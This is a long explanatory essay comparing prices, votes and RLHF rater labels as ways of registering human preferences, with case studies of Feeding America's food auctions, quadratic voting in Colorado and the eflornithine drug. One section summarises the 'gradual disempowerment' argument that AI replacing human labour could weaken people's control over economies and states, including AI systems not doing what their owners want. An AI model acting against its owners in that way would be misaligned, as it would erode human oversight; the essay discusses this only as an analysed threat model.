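# Prices, votes and human rater labels as channels for human preferences

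## How prices, votes and rater labels carry preferences

Prices, votes and rater labels each turn the preferences of many people into a signal that rewards or penalises an institution or a machine. Firms survive on what customers pay them, and politicians keep office when enough voters back them. Many AI systems, including well-known chatbots, behave as they do partly because people read two answers to the same question and marked the better one. Economists and political theorists have compared markets with elections for generations. Rater labels are newer, and they resemble markets in some respects, elections in others, and neither in a few.

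An arrangement of this kind is a *channel*, and its input is a *preference*, meaning a person's ranking of one option over another as shown by a purchase, ballot or rating. *Intensity* is how strongly the person prefers one option to the other. An *interest* is what is good for a person, which may differ from what they choose, and a *considered judgment* is what someone concludes after information, discussion and time to reflect. For example, when a smoker buys a pack of cigarettes, the sale clearly shows only his preference. He also craves the cigarettes badly (intensity), smoking them damages his lungs (against his interest), and after a long talk with his doctor he might conclude that he would rather never buy another pack (a considered judgment).

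### From signal to goal

Suppose a bakery sells a rye loaf for $5 that costs $3 to make. Each sale leaves $2, which the baker can put toward a second oven, and a lender who sees the accounts may advance the rest. Rivals notice and start baking rye. A bakery that can't sell its bread for more than it costs to make runs out of cash and closes, even if its owner thinks the bread is good. Most of the firms that remain make things people will pay for, and their managers learn to plan around that. In a 1997 essay excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2019), the economist James Buchanan wrote that private owners direct resources into the most productive activities, "as determined by the demands of final consumers".

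The baker responds to *willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give up for something. A sale at $5 shows only that the buyer was willing to pay at least $5. Willingness to pay rises with both the strength of a person's preference and their wealth, and the baker can't easily tell which of the two led a customer to buy.

An election count decides who holds office, and the officeholder then decides many things that were not on the ballot. Voters can remove people whose record they dislike, and politicians who foresee this adjust beforehand. Suppose, as a strict simplification, that voters line up from left to right on a single issue and each votes for the nearer of two candidates. A candidate who takes the middle voter's position cannot lose, because at least half the electorate is closer to her than to any rival. Both candidates therefore move toward the middle, and voters get "an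 echo, not a choice", in the words of Econlib's *Public Choice*. The same article predicts that drafters of ballot initiatives will also choose centrist wording, since they know that immoderate proposals fail. The result is weaker in real elections, which bundle many issues together (Kenneth Arrow's theorem describes the problems that can arise once people rank three or more options).

With AI systems the chain has an extra link. A *rater* is anyone who judges AI outputs for use in training or ranking, whether a paid contractor or an ordinary user who taps a thumbs-up, and a *rater label* is one recorded judgment. In the usual arrangement the AI system produces two answers to a prompt, A and B, and a rater marks the better one. The developer collects many such labels and uses them to build a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual formula for turning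 pairwise choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = s(r(A) − r(B)), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and s is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts the scores to make the labels that raters gave as probable as possible. For a single pair that many people have judged, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share who chose A.

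The next step is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The AI system writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting version. No human reads most of the answers at this stage, because the reward model scores them instead. Developers also train on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, and on judgments from other AI models, so rater labels are one influence among several.

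The last step, training on a reward model, changes the dispositions of the system itself, whereas profit and political office influence people who already have aims of their own. A manager can still decide that a principle is worth losing money for, and a senator can vote her conscience and retire. Because the developer is normally a firm with customers, prices also influence which labels it collects and how it uses them.

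### Buchanan's six distinctions, extended to raters

Buchanan (1954) had compared the market and the ballot much earlier, in *Vote et marché*, the French text of his article "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market". He thought the saying "one dollar, one vote" was only partly apt, because it draws attention to unequal spending power and obscures five other differences that would remain if everybody had the same income. He examined how one person chooses under idealised competition and idealised direct democracy, and set aside the question of which process reaches social goals more efficiently.

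He wrote only about buyers and voters. The remarks on raters under each of his headings extend his scheme by reasoning, and neither he nor any later study has established them.

The three channels differ in how certain people can be about what their choices will bring. A buyer knows what she will get for her money. A voter does not know what her vote will bring, even if she knows exactly what each policy would do, because she cannot foresee how others will vote. Buchanan suspected that no probabilities can be attached to this kind of uncertainty, and concluded that a voter may well not back the option she likes best. A rater is even further from the outcome. A reward model combines her label with thousands of others, and she will seldom learn whether her judgment changed anything. One benefit is that people who cannot predict their effect have little reason to misreport their preferences,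 though a public ranking that shows them their effect can give them one.

Buchanan's second heading is the sense of taking part in a social decision. Shoppers treat prices as given. Voters know that they are choosing for everybody, and Buchanan gave two reasons why this might change their rankings. They may identify with a wider group and rank options by their values rather than their tastes. The options also differ, because a law, unlike a purchase, binds everyone. His example is a competitive trade whose customers buy nearly the same quantity at any price. The owners might all vote for a legal limit on output, which would raise prices for the whole trade, yet none would cut output alone. The same reasoning applies to his drinker who votes for prohibition and his advertiser who votes against billboards.

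Raters may judge for themselves or for other people. A contractor with a page of written guidelines judges on behalf of users she will never meet. A user who gives a thumbs-up to the answer to his own question judges for himself, as a shopper does, and is probably not thinking about how his rating will affect other people's answers. Both kinds of judgment can end up in the same training data.

Buchanan observed that buyers have more responsibility for their choices than voters do. A buyer cannot abstain, and she has reason to weigh the cost and the benefit because she bears both. A voter shares the decision with everyone else, can stay at home, and normally faces no certain benefit or loss from her own ballot. Econlib recounts the political economist Anthony Downs's further argument that one vote is so unlikely to decide an election that voting isn't worth the trouble. Half a century after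 his original observation, Buchanan wrote of a wedge between the act of choosing and its consequences, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013).

He cautioned that although shoppers weigh their costs more exactly than voters do, these may not be the right costs from society's point of view. He also warned that when someone votes for a public project that brings them no benefit, an observer can hardly tell whether they are public-spirited or have failed to consider the expense.

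A contractor who rates answers does not use the ones she approves, so if one contains a plausible mistake, someone else will act on it. Pay and supervision give her a reason to be careful, but she may focus on matching the guidelines or the checker's expectations. An ordinary user lives with the answer but usually rates it before finding out whether the advice worked.

Buchanan thought the fourth heading, the nature of the alternatives, was perhaps among the most important. In a market, a person can divide her income among hundreds of goods and get more of one by taking a little less of another. She cannot divide a vote this way, and votes are not scarce, since everyone gets a new one for each decision. To make shopping resemble voting, Buchanan suggested imagining that each person had to spend her whole income on a single good in each period, and most of the goods now on sale would vanish.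 Much of the difference also comes from what people vote about, since some things, such as a bridge, cannot be provided in part.

Like a voter choosing between two candidates, a rater comparing two answers must choose one as a whole. The rater cannot combine the first paragraph of one with the ending of the other, or propose a third answer. Across many thousands of prompts, though, the labels can add up to a fairly detailed picture of preferences, covering tone in some cases and accuracy in others, which no election could provide.

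Voting can therefore coerce people in a way that buying does not. A buyer gets what she chose, whereas a voter on the losing side must accept a result she voted against. In the lecture *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, the Italian legal philosopher Bruno Leoni (1991) argued more harshly that even the weakest buyer can find something to buy, while outvoted people get what they do not want and pay for it as if they had wanted it. Buchanan acknowledged that where goods must be produced in large increments, a product with too few buyers disappears, and its remaining buyers look rather like outvoted citizens. He did not think the parallel complete, because their earlier purchases had all gone through.

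An outvoted rater loses nothing unless she also uses the product. The result affects the users, most of whom never labelled anything and so had no part in the choice. They can switch to a competing system if one suits them better, so the coercion is milder than a law's, but it grows if all the competitors train on similar labels.

Finally, the three channels distribute power differently. People normally enter markets with unequal means, while voters are, at least ideally, equals. Buchanan insisted that the inequality in markets is one of power and not of freedom, which he defined narrowly as the absence of coercion. A rater's influence depends on how many labels they supply, not on wealth or citizenship. When the raters are contractors, the developer controls their influence by choosing whom to hire, what guidelines they follow and which labels to discard. When ordinary users do the rating,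 those who submit the most ratings have the most influence.

Buchanan argued that a society that prizes consistent individual choice and individual freedom has reason to favour the market. One that cares more about drawing out people's concern for the general interest, or that finds the market's distribution of power unacceptable, may prefer voting. The second reason no longer applies if the society can change the distribution of power separately, by redistributing income. He added that the choice between the two processes must itself be made by voting, but no comparable vote has settled where developers should rely on raters.

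### A town of 100 people

A small invented example shows how far the channels can diverge when everyone's preferences stay fixed. A town of 100 must choose one of two projects, X or Y, and cannot have both. Sixty residents prefer X to Y by 1 unit of welfare each. Thirty prefer Y by 4 units each. Ten rich residents prefer X by 2 units each. A rich resident would pay $10 for a unit of welfare, and everybody else would pay $1. (Many economists doubt that anyone can measure and add up welfare across people. Here the numbers are simply given.)

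| Method | For X | For Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 60 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 80 | 30 × 4 = 120 | Y |
| Votes, everyone turns out | 70 | 30 | X |
| Votes, a quarter of the 60 turn out | 15 + 10 = 25 | 30 | Y |
| Willingness to pay | $60 + $200 = $260 | $120 | X |
| Error-free labels from an even sample | 70% | 30% | X, by a reward gap of about 0.85 |

The full vote and the money both favor X, against total welfare, but for unrelated reasons. The vote gives every resident the same *weight* (how much one person's preference counts in the result compared with another's), so it ignores that the thirty care four times as much as the sixty. Money reflects intensity but multiplies it by wealth, so the ten rich residents supply $200 of the $260 for X. If the rich, too, would pay only $1 per unit, the totals would be $80 for X and $120 for Y, and Y would win. In this town, the price signal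 is wrong entirely because wealth is unequal, which is Buchanan's point about changing the distribution of power separately.

Low turnout gives the better result, partly because people who care little are more likely to stay at home, so the count can partly reflect how strongly people care. But turnout also depends on free time, transport and organisation. If the thirty had been the ones working double shifts, fewer of them would have voted and they would have lost.

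Vote-trading also lets the strength of people's preferences affect the outcome, whether or not a project is worth its cost to the town. The chapter *Simple Majority Voting* in Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* notes that, without such trading, a nearly indifferent voter counts as much as the most concerned. Suppose that 21 of the sixty agree to back Y in return for support on another matter that is worth more than 1 unit to each of them. Y then wins by 51 to 49. Leoni took a contrasting example from the same book, in which ten voters in a hundred stand to share a $100 benefit that costs everybody $1. The ten refund that dollar to 41 others, and the measure passes. Each of the ten receives $10 for an outlay of $5.10, the 41 break even, and the other 49 pay $1 each and get nothing.

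For rater labels, assume that every resident is equally likely to rate the pair and reports his or her preference without error. Seventy per cent of the labels favour X, and the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If the thirty preferred Y by 400 units each instead of 4, the gap would still be 0.85. In this case the gap measures only how many people prefer X, not how much better X is. It would reflect some intensity if raters made more errors when they cared less. Training that pushes hard toward the higher score will favour X for everyone, including the thirty who prefer Y. Unlike a bridge, which everyone must share, a chatbot could often give different people different answers, so a single reward score can impose an all-or-none result where the subject did not require one.

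The price figures need a similar caution. Markets work best for goods that can be divided. If X and Y had been kinds of bread, seventy people would have bought one and thirty the other, and nobody would have lost. For a single project, the $260 and $120 are amounts that a survey or an auction might find, and the minority goes without. Leoni gives the example of 51 people who pool a dollar each to buy the only gadget on sale, while the other 49 go without it. The table also doesn't show whether X is in the interest of the sixty, or whether they would still want it after spending an evening listening to the thirty.

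### How much the channels steer

Economies and governments serve people better than such crude channels would suggest. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that two things keep large social systems broadly producing what people want. One is explicit action, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is that economies, states and cultures have always needed human labour and thought to run. They think the second is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.

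They worry about what happens if AI replaces much of that labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and around 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. People can send signals through prices chiefly because they earn wages, so without large-scale redistribution, losing those wages would weaken the price channel. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. On this view, votes and purchases have drawn much of their influence from the need for human labour, and AI could remove that need gradually, with no sudden takeover.

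According to a published reply, the convincing versions of this argument depend on a separate failure, either AI systems that do not do what their owners want or a concentration of power among a few humans. If AI systems serve their owners faithfully, people without wages can still hold capital, have AI systems invest it for them, and tax AI income through the state, so they would continue to direct demand as consumers. Defenders of the argument answer that property rights and taxation both depend on the state, and that people would rely on the state more just as it became less dependent on them. A pensioner who loses her pension may not be able to earn the money back as a worker who loses her savings can.

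The reply seriously weakens the idea that automation alone would lead to disempowerment. It does less to weaken the claim that purchases and ballots have never been the only means of steering, which is about the present and needs no forecast. Nobody has measured how much each of the two supports contributes. Researchers can, however, examine how well a channel works by itself in cases where they have both a record of purchases, ballots or labels and some independent evidence of what people wanted.

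### Criteria for judging the cases

Six questions apply to each case. How finely does the channel register preferences: does it pick up a bare ranking only, or intensity as well, and does it keep intensity apart from wealth? Whom does it count, and with what weight? How easily can someone manipulate it, by spending money, organising a bloc or misreporting? How quickly do errors come to light and get corrected? (A bad loaf can lose its customer by the next morning, while a bad mayor may have years left to serve and a faulty reward model can shape a system until somebody retrains it.)

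The fifth question is whom the channel leaves out. *Third parties* are those affected by a choice who do not pay, vote or rate, including animals and people not yet born. The sixth question is how much the result differs from people's considered judgment. This is the hardest to check, because someone must first give people the information and time they need, then ask them again.

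## Bidding with allotted budgets: food banks and the Colorado legislature

In the invented town, money favoured the wrong project only because some residents were richer. One remedy is to keep the bidding but give each bidder an agreed budget. Feeding America, a nonprofit that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, has run auctions in an invented currency since 2005. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives gave themselves tokens and used them to buy votes on spending bills.

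### The queue for donated food

The Chicago economist Prendergast (2017) sat on the committee that designed the auctions, which he describes in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*. Before 2005, food banks waited in a queue. Each one's place depended on how much food it had received relative to its "Goal Factor", roughly the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. When a food bank reached the front, Feeding America offered it a truckload and gave it four to six hours to answer. The food bank had to pay for transport. If it refused, it lost its place just as if it had accepted, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared and Feeding America needed someone to take the food.

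The queue worked well by its own standard, since a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received about 1.01% more food by weight. But a pound of potatoes counted the same as a pound of pasta, and Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food that food banks handled. The rest came directly from manufacturers, distributors and shops, and head office knew little about it. In Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), Prendergast recalls an Idaho director named Roger who kept getting potatoes when he already had a warehouse full. Another food bank may have been short of potatoes, but Feeding America could make only one offer at a time, and after a few refusals the food might spoil or the donor might lose patience.

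### Shares and auctions

The committee of eight food bank directors, three Feeding America staff and four Chicago academics met for over a year. Its members knew that charging for food would show who wanted it, but that food banks in wealthy areas raise more money and would outbid the rest. They therefore created a currency called *shares*, which can only be spent on food in the auctions. Each food bank received an opening balance in proportion to its Goal Factor. At midnight each day, Feeding America divides the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again by Goal Factor, so those with more poor people to feed receive more. If the yearly supply of food rises by 5%, Feeding America issues 5% more shares, which keeps prices steady enough for directors to use past prices as a guide.

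About 50 truckloads are offered on a typical day, each weighing 25,000 to 30,000 pounds. Food banks submit sealed bids by noon or by 4 pm, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Prendergast had argued for charging the winner only the second-highest bid, which gives food banks less reason to bid below what a load is worth to them. Other members thought "you pay what you bid" was clearer, and their rule was adopted. The recorded prices therefore probably understate the most the winners would have paid.

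Some loads sell at negative prices. A food bank can bid as low as minus 2,000 shares, in which case it receives 2,000 shares for taking the load. Food banks bid this way when a truckload costs more to fetch and store than it is worth to their clients, but the donor still wants it gone. Under the queue, Feeding America pressed food banks to take such food. Now it goes to the food bank that will accept the fewest shares for taking it. These loads made up 11% of the total in the first two years and 5% in 2010 and 2011. Prendergast writes that they typically contain produce or fizzy drinks, but he also writes in a note that the system bars negative prices for produce, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. He explains that negative prices are barred because produce is so plentiful that the average price might otherwise fall below zero on some days, and everyone's balance would then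 shrink at midnight.

### What the bids revealed

Prendergast calculated the average price per pound of each type of good from 64,570 auctions held between 2005 and 2011. Produce sold for 7.7% of the median price and drinks for 11.6%. Cereal, diapers and pasta each sold for more than three times the median. A food bank could get 49 pounds of produce for the price of one pound of cereal.

These prices are unlike any supermarket's. An extra pound of vegetables was worth almost nothing to food banks because they already received so many from other donors, not because they disliked vegetables. The price of produce depended on the stock in some 200 warehouses, which Feeding America had never been able to observe.

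Friedrich Hayek described this use of prices in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that much of the information an economy needs is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", scattered among people who could never report all of it to a planner. In his example, the price of tin rises if a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, and users everywhere economise without needing to know which happened. FEE, a free-market foundation, connects the food auctions with Hayek's argument. The Idaho potatoes fit it well, because the director can stop bidding on potatoes and does not have to send head office an inventory.

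The auctions support only part of what Hayek believed. He defended economies in which people spend what they earn or own, whereas Feeding America sets every budget centrally and controls the supply of money. It gave up only deciding which food each food bank should receive.

That decision made a large difference. Prendergast divided goods into those more and less expensive than average, and food banks by which kind they tended to buy. He called the buyers of expensive goods "food rich" because he reasoned that they already had plenty of staples. Under the queue, an average food bank would have received 1.91 million pounds of cheap food and 573,000 pounds of expensive food a year. If both groups had spent all their shares, the food-rich banks would have given up over 700,000 pounds of cheap food for about 100,000 more pounds of expensive food. The food-poor banks would have given up about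 60,000 pounds of expensive food for 400,000 more pounds of cheap food.

The food-rich banks left some of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. The food-poor banks ended up with 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than before. Needs also changed from month to month as fridges filled up and local donations varied. When Prendergast looked at two-month periods instead of several years, the extra cheap food bought by the banks that were food poor at the time rose from 20% to 94%. Much of the benefit therefore came from shifting food to banks with temporary shortages, which a planner would have missed even with a good annual survey.

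Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimated that the new pattern raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks saved another $16 million by collecting from closer donors. Altmann used a bidding model that allows for stocks outsiders cannot see, and estimated that the gain was equivalent to 32.7% more food. Altmann's job-market paper reports a 17.1% rise in welfare. These figures measure different things, so they do not form a range of estimates for a single value.

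Altmann also found that most of the gain came from allocating food in batches rather than one load at a time. That weakens the case for prices somewhat, because Feeding America might have offered many loads at once without an auction. Prendergast considered better central systems but concluded that none would work nearly as well as the auctions, given the information Feeding America had.

All these estimates infer value from what food banks bid for, but the food banks' clients do not bid. If a director misjudges what hungry families want, the mistake can last for years even when prices are perfectly efficient.

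### The directors' objections

Many directors disliked the idea of a market because the market economy had left many of their clients behind. "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," said John Arnold of the Western Michigan food bank, who sat on the committee. As the talks went on, Prendergast found that most objections were about details that might favour large food banks over small ones, and the committee dealt with these one by one.

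Sealed bids prevent a large food bank from assigning someone to watch an auction and outbid everyone in the final minute, and Feeding America posts every load at least two hours before bidding closes. Small food banks that have no use for a whole truckload can bid together and split it. Because a truckload of cereal might cost more than a small food bank's entire balance, food banks with a below-median Goal Factor can borrow shares without interest. Directors who had never bid online had three months to practise on a simulation and could ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them. A committee of three directors could grant extra shares for anything the formula missed, such as a factory closure.

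Food banks used some of these protections more than others. Loans were used in 4% of winning bids in the first 18 months and about 11% between 2008 and 2011. Joint bids made up between 1.2% and 2% of the total, though they accounted for half the wins of the five food banks that used them most. Food banks delegated their bidding only when a director was on holiday, and the appeals committee never met.

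Prendergast takes all this as strong evidence that small food banks did not lose out. An idle appeals committee is weak evidence by itself, because people may not appeal if they expect to be refused. His later finding that small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition, is more convincing. Arnold became one of the keenest users and bought mostly the cheaper goods.

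Food banks can also auction their own surplus and keep the shares they earn. These sales added about 12 million pounds of food a year. Total donations rose by over 100 million pounds after the change, though the timing alone does not prove that the auctions caused the whole increase.

Feeding America still uses the system, but Prendergast cautions that its circumstances are unusual. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, and the same food banks keep bidding indefinitely. A director who sees nothing useful today can therefore save her shares for tomorrow, which legislators cannot do when they choose once a year from a list of bills.

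### Why the votes cost their square

Early in 2019, the Colorado legislature had $40 million for more than 100 bills that would together cost over $120 million, according to The Colorado Sun. The year before, each House Democrat had cast 15 votes for 15 bills. Chris Hansen, who later chaired the House Appropriations Committee, said the result was a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. A friend introduced him to Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft and the best-known advocate of *quadratic voting*, in which a voter spends n² tokens to cast n votes on the same question. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) had proposed it as a way to give more weight to people with more at stake. Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019) explains that a voter with 100 tokens can cast ten votes on one bill or five on each of four.

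The reason for the square is easiest to see with a single decision and votes that cost something the voter would rather keep. Suppose she values her preferred result at v and thinks each vote she casts raises its chance by p. Then n votes bring an expected gain of pvn and cost n², and she chooses n to maximise

pvn − n²

A small increase in n gains a voter pv per vote and costs her 2n per vote, so she buys votes until the two are equal, at n = pv/2. If everyone has the same p, someone who cares four times as much buys four times as many votes. Each side's votes then add up to p/2 times the total value it places on winning, so the side with the larger total wins.

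If n votes cost n^k, with k greater than 1, the same reasoning gives n = (pv/k)^(1/(k − 1)), which is proportional to v only when k is 2. When k is 3, someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many votes.

A linear price has the opposite problem. The voter's net gain becomes n(pv − 1), so she buys nothing if pv is less than 1 and every vote she can afford if it is more than 1. A few people with extreme preferences or a lot of money could then outvote everyone else. If she had a fixed number of tokens to spend across several bills at a linear price, she would put them all on the bill with the highest pv.

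With a quadratic price and 100 tokens, she spreads her votes in proportion to how much she values each bill, if p is the same for every bill. Two bills worth 4 and 3 units to her get 8 and 6 votes, which cost 64 and 36 tokens. A rater choosing between two answers has no such way to record how much better one is.

Weyl and the statistician Steven Lalley proved a more general result, in which p depends on how everybody votes instead of being taken as given. In their model, people pay to vote, have independent values, act in their own interest and do not collude. As the electorate grows, the expected welfare loss from wrong decisions shrinks toward zero. They wrote that selfish voters "are led, as if by an invisible hand, to advance the interests of society", a line quoted in Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*. Each of these conditions matters, and the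 town of 100 shows what happens when some of them do not hold.

### The town votes again

In that town, sixty people preferred project X by 1 unit of welfare, thirty preferred Y by 4 units, and ten rich residents preferred X by 2 units. The table shows the result of quadratic voting under several ways of paying. The calculations allow fractional votes and assume that p is the same for everyone and, where there are two decisions, for both.

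| What voters spend | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something equally costly in welfare to all | 40p | 60p | Y |
| Dollars | 130p | 60p | X |
| 100 tokens each, no other decision | 700 | 300 | X |
| 100 tokens each, plus a second decision worth 3 units to everyone | 245 | 240 | X |
| 100 tokens each, plus a second decision worth 4 units to everyone | 190 | 212 | Y |

The first row is the ideal case and matches total welfare. When residents buy votes with dollars, wealth affects the result again. A rich resident would pay $20 to get X, so she buys twenty times as many votes as one of the sixty, though she cares only twice as much.

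Tokens remove the effect of wealth, but when there is only one decision, people have nothing else to spend them on. Everyone casts ten votes, and the town is back to majority rule. A second decision gives the sixty a reason to save their tokens for it, which is why Y can win in the last row. The result changes between the last two rows only because the other question matters slightly more, not because anyone feels differently about X or Y.

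Equal token budgets show how much a person cares about one issue compared with another, but not whether she cares more than her neighbour does. A legislator who is desperate about every bill and one who is mildly interested in every bill will cast the same ballot if their priorities are in the same proportions. The token count therefore approximates total welfare only if everyone has about the same amount at stake across the whole ballot. Instead of assuming this, Feeding America gave more shares to areas with more poverty, which required it to judge how much each food bank's demand should count.

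### Mistaken beliefs and private deals

Votes also depend on p, which people can misjudge. If the sixty believed that each of their votes counted for twice as much as it did, they would buy twice as many. In the first row of the table, X would then win 70p to 60p.

In Colorado's 2019 session, proposals to legalise sports betting and to end taxpayer refunds permanently received few votes, though they were among the most significant. According to Hansen, his colleagues knew leaders would fund these proposals anyway, so they saved their tokens. That was sensible, since their votes would not have changed the outcome, but it meant the ranking did not accurately measure how much lawmakers cared about each proposal.

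In a national election, p is so close to zero that people following the formula would buy almost no votes. The law professor Louis Kaplow and the economist Scott Duke Kominers argued in 2017 that social and psychological forces would then largely determine who turned out and how many votes they cast. Their objection applies less to a caucus of 41, where a few votes can move a bill up the list.

Collusion is a danger even in a small group. Suppose two lawmakers each care about only one bill, a different one for each. Acting alone, each spends 100 tokens to cast ten votes for their own bill. If they make a deal, each can spend 98 tokens to cast seven votes for each bill, and both bills get 14. Four lawmakers with four bills could raise each bill's total to 20 in the same way. The lawmakers care no more about these bills than before, but the bills can now outrank others whose supporters made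 no deal. Ten votes for a bill cost one person 100 tokens but cost ten people only one token each, so a group that can spread its votes gets more of them for the same number of tokens.

A secret ballot makes these deals hard to enforce, because neither partner can check how the other voted. Hansen wanted secrecy so that members could vote without pressure from their peers.

### What became of the Colorado ballot

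In the spring of 2019, the 41 House Democrats each received 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. None spent everything on one bill, and many spread their votes widely, since the first vote on any bill takes only one token. A bill on equal pay for women finished first by a large margin, and health care took five of the top ten places. Hansen told The Colorado Sun, "We got a better signal with less noise."

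It is less clear that the quadratic price was responsible. Hansen said that many of the bills would undoubtedly have received money under any procedure, and legislative leaders still funded some low-ranked ones, including an overhaul of sales tax collection. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead that year, and Rachel Zenzinger, who ran the Senate's appropriations committee, thought this produced a similar outcome with less trouble. Nobody could compare the two methods properly, because House members mostly backed bills from their own chamber and may not have known the Senate's well.

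The method spread anyway. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes trials among state agencies from 2020. It was published by RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl helped launch to promote such ideas. In one trial, ten public and private agencies considered 19 proposals on behavioural health and strongly backed a new state agency. The governor endorsed the new agency, but his office did not adopt some of the other results. Senate Democrats joined the legislative polls in 2021 and Senate Republicans in 2022.

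By then some lawmakers had begun to complain. In KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado’s statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022), State Senator Kerry Donovan blamed the poll for the failure of her bill to spend $3 million a year on investigating wildfires. It had passed the Senate unanimously but never got another hearing in the House. Although the ballot hid lawmakers' votes from one another and from the public, she said lobbyists knew when it took place and emailed members just beforehand.

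Party leaders first released the totals in 2023, when each Democrat had 99 credits to spend across 140 bills. KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) quotes Hansen saying the results "highly correlate" with which bills pass. Senate president Steve Fenberg called them just one data point. Outsiders could not see how any individual had voted, and RadicalxChange, which ran the software, destroyed the individual score sheets after adding them up.

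In July 2023 a conservative nonprofit sued, and in January 2024 Judge David Goldberg ruled that the poll was an illegal secret ballot. Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2024) calls quadratic voting "a useful tool" and permits it if lawmakers comply with the open meetings and records laws. They would have to make their votes public, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Lawmakers may report their preferences more honestly in private, but secrecy keeps constituents from rewarding or punishing them for their votes. Public votes would also let lawmakers check whether colleagues had kept their deals.

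RadicalxChange now calls the method "plural voting". Its *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* dates the Colorado project from 2019 to 2023. In April 2024, Democrats instead picked their top bills from three lists in a signed survey, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). Five bills tied for first place among the Senate Democrats' choices for bills costing more than $200,000.

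## Eflornithine: a sleeping-sickness drug sold to remove facial hair

Feeding America could protect poorer food banks from being outbid because it issued the currency they bid with. Patients who need a medicine have no such protection, and a drug company sees their demand only as the amount that they, their governments or their donors can pay. In the 1990s a manufacturer stopped making eflornithine, the best drug for late-stage sleeping sickness, because it earned no profit. A few years later eflornithine went on sale in the United States in a cream for women with unwanted facial hair.

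### One compound, two groups of buyers

Tsetse flies spread sleeping sickness in rural sub-Saharan Africa. Once the parasite reaches the brain, it causes confusion, disrupted sleep, coma and, without treatment, death. For decades the usual drug for this stage was melarsoprol, an arsenic compound. It killed one in twenty patients, according to *Sleeping sickness* (2026) by the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit drug developer funded by governments and foundations. By the end of the twentieth century, melarsoprol was also failing in up to 30% of cases in some areas.

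*The Death and Life of the Resurrection Drug* (Ebikeme, 2014) recounts how cancer research at the Merrell Research Institute in Strasbourg produced eflornithine in the 1970s. Chemists designed it to block an enzyme that cells need to multiply, but it did little against tumours. Cyrus Bacchi, a biochemist who studied the sleeping-sickness parasite, got 25 grams from the company and put it in the drinking water of infected mice, which survived. The clinician Simon Van Nieuwenhove then took some to southern Sudan in his suitcase and gave it, mixed with fruit juice, to 20 patients. Most recovered, including people in the late stage of the disease. In a Brussels hospital in 1983, a comatose woman whose doctors had called her condition terminal woke on the third day of treatment.

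The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved eflornithine for sleeping sickness in 1990. Hoechst Marion Roussel, which had inherited the drug through mergers, stopped making it in 1995 because it was unprofitable, according to *Supply of sleeping sickness drugs confirmed* by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF's doctors were treating patients in the epidemic areas. Ebikeme dates the end of production to 1999, which may be when the shortage became acute, since Gombe describes the drug as almost completely gone by then. The World Health Organization (WHO) and MSF looked for another manufacturer but found none, according to the medical review *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis*.

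In 2000 the FDA approved the cream, Vaniqa, which Bristol-Myers Squibb sold for $54 a tube, according to MSF. Production of the drug for sleeping-sickness patients had already stopped, so the cream did not take it away from them. Wanting the cream is also reasonable, since facial hair causes some women real distress. But only the cream's buyers could pay enough to keep a factory running.

While talks with the companies were going badly, an MSF pharmacist happened to see a tube of Vaniqa and recognised the ingredient. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* then showed patients dying or enduring melarsoprol, followed by the Vaniqa advertisement. In May 2001 Aventis, the successor company, agreed to donate eflornithine and two older drugs. UN News' *UN health agency, drug company team up to fight sleeping sickness* reported a commitment of $25 million over five years, when only about 10% of sufferers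 were getting proper treatment. Bristol-Myers Squibb paid for the bulk material for 60,000 vials, about a year's supply, according to The Pharma Letter's *Aventis and Novartis offer African drug aid*. MSF welcomed the deal but said a full control programme would cost $40 million a year, eight times the annual value of the donation.

### Cases since the agreement

Countries reported almost 40,000 cases in 1998, and WHO's *Human African Trypanosomiasis* estimates that another 300,000 went undetected and untreated. Reported cases fell from 26,574 in 2000 to 583 in 2024, according to WHO (2025). Teams have screened about 2 million people a year, so the fall isn't due to reduced screening. But screening and fly control make it difficult to say how much of the fall the donated drugs caused. WHO estimated in 2006 that its work with the company had saved 110,000 lives, a figure reproduced in Business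 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WHO and sanofi-aventis expand programme to fight neglected tropical diseases*.

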